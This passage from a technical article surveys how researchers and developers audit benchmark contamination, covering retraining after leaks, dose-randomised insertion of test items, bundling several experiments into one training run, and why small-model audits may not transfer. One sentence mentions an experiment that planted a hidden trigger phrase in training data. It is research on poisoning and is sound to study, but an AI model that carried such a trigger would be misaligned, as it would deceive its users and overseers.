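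This effect was large in the geolocation study by Jiang and colleagues, which compared PLONK's two versions on 126,972 images from only 1,599 photographers. Given PLONK's two scores, the 95% interval around its 26.6-point drop would have been at most ±0.5 points if the images had been independent. The study's bootstrap over photographers gave ±3.8 points. The test set therefore gave no more precision than about 2,000 independent images would have.

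A benchmark can be free of overlap and still have this problem. Im2GPS3k, another geolocation benchmark, shares no photographers with its usual training set, but only 198 people took its 2,997 photographs, and ten of them took a third. The auditor needs more photographers, because more seeds or more pictures by the same people would not help much.

### What developers did when they found a leak

The best-known decision not to retrain concerns GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) report that they searched the training data for overlap with all their benchmarks and tried to remove it, but a bug in the filter left some in. They discovered this after training the model and write that retraining "was not feasible" because of the cost, so they estimated the effect of the remaining overlap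 on the finished model instead. They also dropped four language-modelling tests based on Wikipedia because the training data contained all of them.

A paired audit of a smaller model would have been feasible. Brown and colleagues had trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens as the full model, so they already had the original model for each pair. By a common estimate, the computation needed to train a language model is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so retraining the 1.3-billion-parameter version on properly cleaned data would have taken less than 1% of the full model's computation. This audit would have measured the inflation only for the smaller model, but it would not have had to assume that the leaked questions were as hard as the others.

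Developers still give cost as a reason for not retraining. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025), which studies models that answer spoken questions, concedes that a causal test would be better than its comparison on finished models, but cites "the significant overhead of re-training".

Other developers have retrained, at least in part. Marin, an open-source project, describes one case in its *Marin 32B Retrospective*. Near the end of training a 32-billion-parameter language model, the team switched to a data mixture with more mathematics. The model did well on most benchmarks but scored 54.7% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, about 22 points below the weakest model the team compared it with. The cause was a file of GSM8K test questions that had leaked into the training data with a public mathematics collection. The team had already changed its software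 to skip the file, but the training run used an older copy of the data.

The leaked answers lowered the score. The leaked solutions left out the calculation marks that appear in the standard version of the test, and the team thinks the model had learned the leaked format so well that it did worse with the standard one. The model did much better with a prompt closer to the leaked format.

The team repaired the model by going back to a version saved before the leak, discarding the 1.07 trillion tokens of training since then, and repeating that phase with different mathematics data. The GSM8K score rose 14 points to 69.1%, but the rise cannot all be attributed to the leak because the team also changed how it shuffled the data and later added Python code.

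The repair took about a sixth of the computation used to train the finished model. By the same estimate as before, that is about two thirds of what was used to train GPT-3. Restarting part-way works only if the team saved a version of the model from before the leak, which is impossible if the test data were in the training data from the start.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports an experiment that retrained models from random weights to test whether a rule for choosing training texts beats random choice only because it picks more texts that contain test questions. The researchers searched a pool of 630 million texts and removed any that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark, which was 0.13% of the pool. They applied each rule to the remaining texts, chose 126 million as before, and trained new 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens. They compared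 each new model with the old one that used the same seed. The rule still beat random choice, so the overlap they had removed could not explain its advantage.

The pool was five times as large as the training set, so the researchers could replace the data they removed and did not need a size-matched control. Each run used less than 1/500 of the computation used to train GPT-3. Small models were enough because the researchers were testing the selection rule rather than one particular large model.

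### Cheaper designs

#### Changing only part of the system

If a method looks up similar images in a database, the auditor can remove the leaked images from the database without retraining the network. Jiang and colleagues did this for the Flickr benchmark YFCC4k. They treat the resulting drops of 9 to 13 points as lower bounds, because the networks that search the database were also trained on images by the same photographers.

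The design also allows a check that takes very little extra work. Jiang and colleagues ran one of the methods, G3, on Im2GPS3k with the same images removed from its database. The removal should have made no difference, because none of the Im2GPS3k photographers had images in the original database. The score went from 13.78% to 13.85%, so the drop on YFCC4k was not a general effect of having a smaller database.

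An auditor can also cut costs by starting from an existing model and planting test items in some extra training, as Kocyigit and Yildirim did. But the auditor then doesn't know what the model had already trained on. The leak also comes later than one at the start of training, and the Hubble experiments show that timing matters a lot.

#### Leaking items at different rates within one run

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a set of language models for studying memorisation. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens), and two versions of the text. The "standard" version is ordinary web text, and the "perturbed" version is the same text, in nearly the same order, with added book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions with answers.

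The researchers inserted each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random (for smaller datasets, the options were 0, 1, 16 or 256). They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the items, so that the counts would be right. In total, the insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller training text and 0.016% of the larger one.

The random choice makes the seen and unseen items equally hard on average, so the gap between them within a single model is a fair estimate of what exposure adds. One run also gives results for six doses, and any variation in the run's overall performance affects all six.

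But this comparison misses any gain that spreads from the seen items to the unseen ones, as happened with the MuSR reasoning questions. Comparing the perturbed models with the standard ones can reveal such a gain. Wei and colleagues did this on the items they had never inserted. The perturbed models did slightly better on one benchmark and in some tests on another, slightly worse on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and no better on the rest.

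A single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks for models trained on 100 billion tokens. With 500 billion tokens, memorisation grew more slowly as the number of copies increased. In a separate set of 1-billion-parameter models, items inserted only in the first quarter of training had no remaining effect by the end. Inserting items only in the last quarter had a stronger effect than spreading the same number over the whole run.

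A 1-billion-parameter run on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 GPU-hours, and an 8-billion-parameter run took 7,620. If GPU-hours grow in proportion to the amount of text, the eight main models took about 105,000, more than the 117 hypothetical image-model runs would take. The whole project used about 200,000. Without the random doses, each of the five exposure levels would have needed its own perturbed model, five times as many as the project trained.

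Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for each dose, and the cost limited their models to 344 million parameters. They call mixing doses in one run "cheaper but messier".

An auditor could use the same idea on a real leak by deleting the copies of a random half of the leaked images and training one new model. Accuracy on the half that stayed estimates E, and accuracy on the deleted half estimates E0. If 300 of 10,000 test images had leaked and accuracy was around 90%, the estimated inflation would have a standard error of about 0.1 points. The auditor would not learn how much the result varies with the seed, or whether the leaked images also helped with the rest of the test set.

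#### Many experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten unrelated experiments into one training run. One leaked benchmark questions, while others taught the model invented facts, planted a hidden trigger phrase, or tested whether the model could complete texts it had never trained on. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data.

They trained their main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. This took 15 days on eight GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Ten separate runs would have taken 28,800 GPU-hours. They only had to train the last tenth of the unmodified twin's run themselves, because they had copied the starting weights and data order of OLMo-2-1B, a model whose intermediate versions are also public.

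For the leakage experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk used questions from seven benchmarks. They left 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted 8,000 others 4 times each, 5,000 others 12 times, 2,000 others 36 times and 2,000 others 144 times. Accuracy was about 1 point higher on the questions with 4 copies than on those left out, and 19 points higher on those with 144. The 19-point gap is far outside the noise, but the 1-point gap could be zero, because its 95% interval is about ±1.5 points with groups of 8,000 and 10,000 questions and accuracy around 55%. Bordt and Pawelczyk also suspect that their groups of questions differed somewhat in difficulty.

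One experiment could change the result of another in the same run. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if the distribution of each outcome doesn't depend on which other experiments are in the run. Checking this directly for ten experiments would require training a model for each of the 1,024 possible combinations.

They approximated it with short runs. They took a partly trained version of OLMo-2-1B, trained it a little further with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all ten experiments. They repeated this for each experiment, and once with all ten together, to measure how much each one affects the others. They found no significant effects between experiments. The same test did detect effects between benchmarks, including the 6.2-point rise on ARC-Challenge, so it can find interference.

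Short runs may miss effects that build up slowly. Testing experiments in pairs can miss effects that appear only when three or more are combined, although the run with all ten together partly covers this. The test was also unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, which removed text instead of adding it.

Other evidence also suggests that the experiments did not interfere with one another much. Five of them repeated earlier studies and got broadly the same results. On 10,000 benchmark questions that neither model had trained on, the modified model scored 55.15% and the unmodified one 55.51%. This gap of 0.36 percentage points is small for a language-model experiment but larger than the inflation that many image audits are meant to measure.

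Wei and colleagues checked for interference in Hubble more directly by training three extra models, one with only the books, one with only the personal information and one with only the test sets. Each behaved like the combined model on its own kind of material. The test sets could still have interfered with each other, because they were all in the same model.

Bordt and Pawelczyk leave open whether their approach works for images. They think it works for language models because these models learn many separate tasks at once. An image classifier has a single task, so changes to one part of its training data may be more likely to affect results elsewhere.

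### From a cheap audit to the real leak

Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Wei's team, Schaeffer's team, and Bordt and Pawelczyk all found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies. But larger models may have less room to gain, and developers usually train them on more text, so an auditor cannot assume that the effect grows with size.

Some abilities do not appear in small models. When Bordt and Pawelczyk added mathematics problems to the training data, models with 546 million parameters or more learned to solve new problems, but the smallest model, with 179 million, did not. An audit on the smallest model would have missed this benefit. Testing several sizes shows whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size, though a trend from 1 to 8 billion parameters is weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

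Planting test items is also not the exact reverse of removing them, because researchers usually plant clean copies with the correct answer, while real leaks include cropped pictures, wrong labels, and captions that don't mention what the test asks about. The form of the copies can change the direction of the effect, as it did for Marin. Similarly, Wei and colleagues inserted WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form, then tested the model by having it fill in the blank. The model did worse as they inserted more copies.

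The first few copies of an item may have a large effect and later ones very little, so removing only some of them can have almost no effect. Suppose the web data contain ten copies of a test image and the search finds eight. A model that makes 32 passes through the data, as CLIP did, still trains on that image 64 times. The "cleaned" model will then do too well on it, and the audit will underestimate the inflation.

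A clean result therefore applies only to the overlap the auditor looked for. A search for 13 shared words misses most rewordings, so *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* goes too far in arguing that a model trained on its cleaned pool "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on". *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), another version of Spiesberger and colleagues' paper, reports that fine-tuning on a realistic mixture of reworded test questions and clean text still raised scores by around 15%.

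A search can also fail for technical reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open language model, reports that the first version of its cleaning tool did not work on the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD v2 because of an error in preparing the text. The tool also mishandled DROP, whose short questions each refer to a longer passage. The team fixed both problems. Retraining with more seeds would not have revealed them, because every cleaned model would have trained on the same missed questions.
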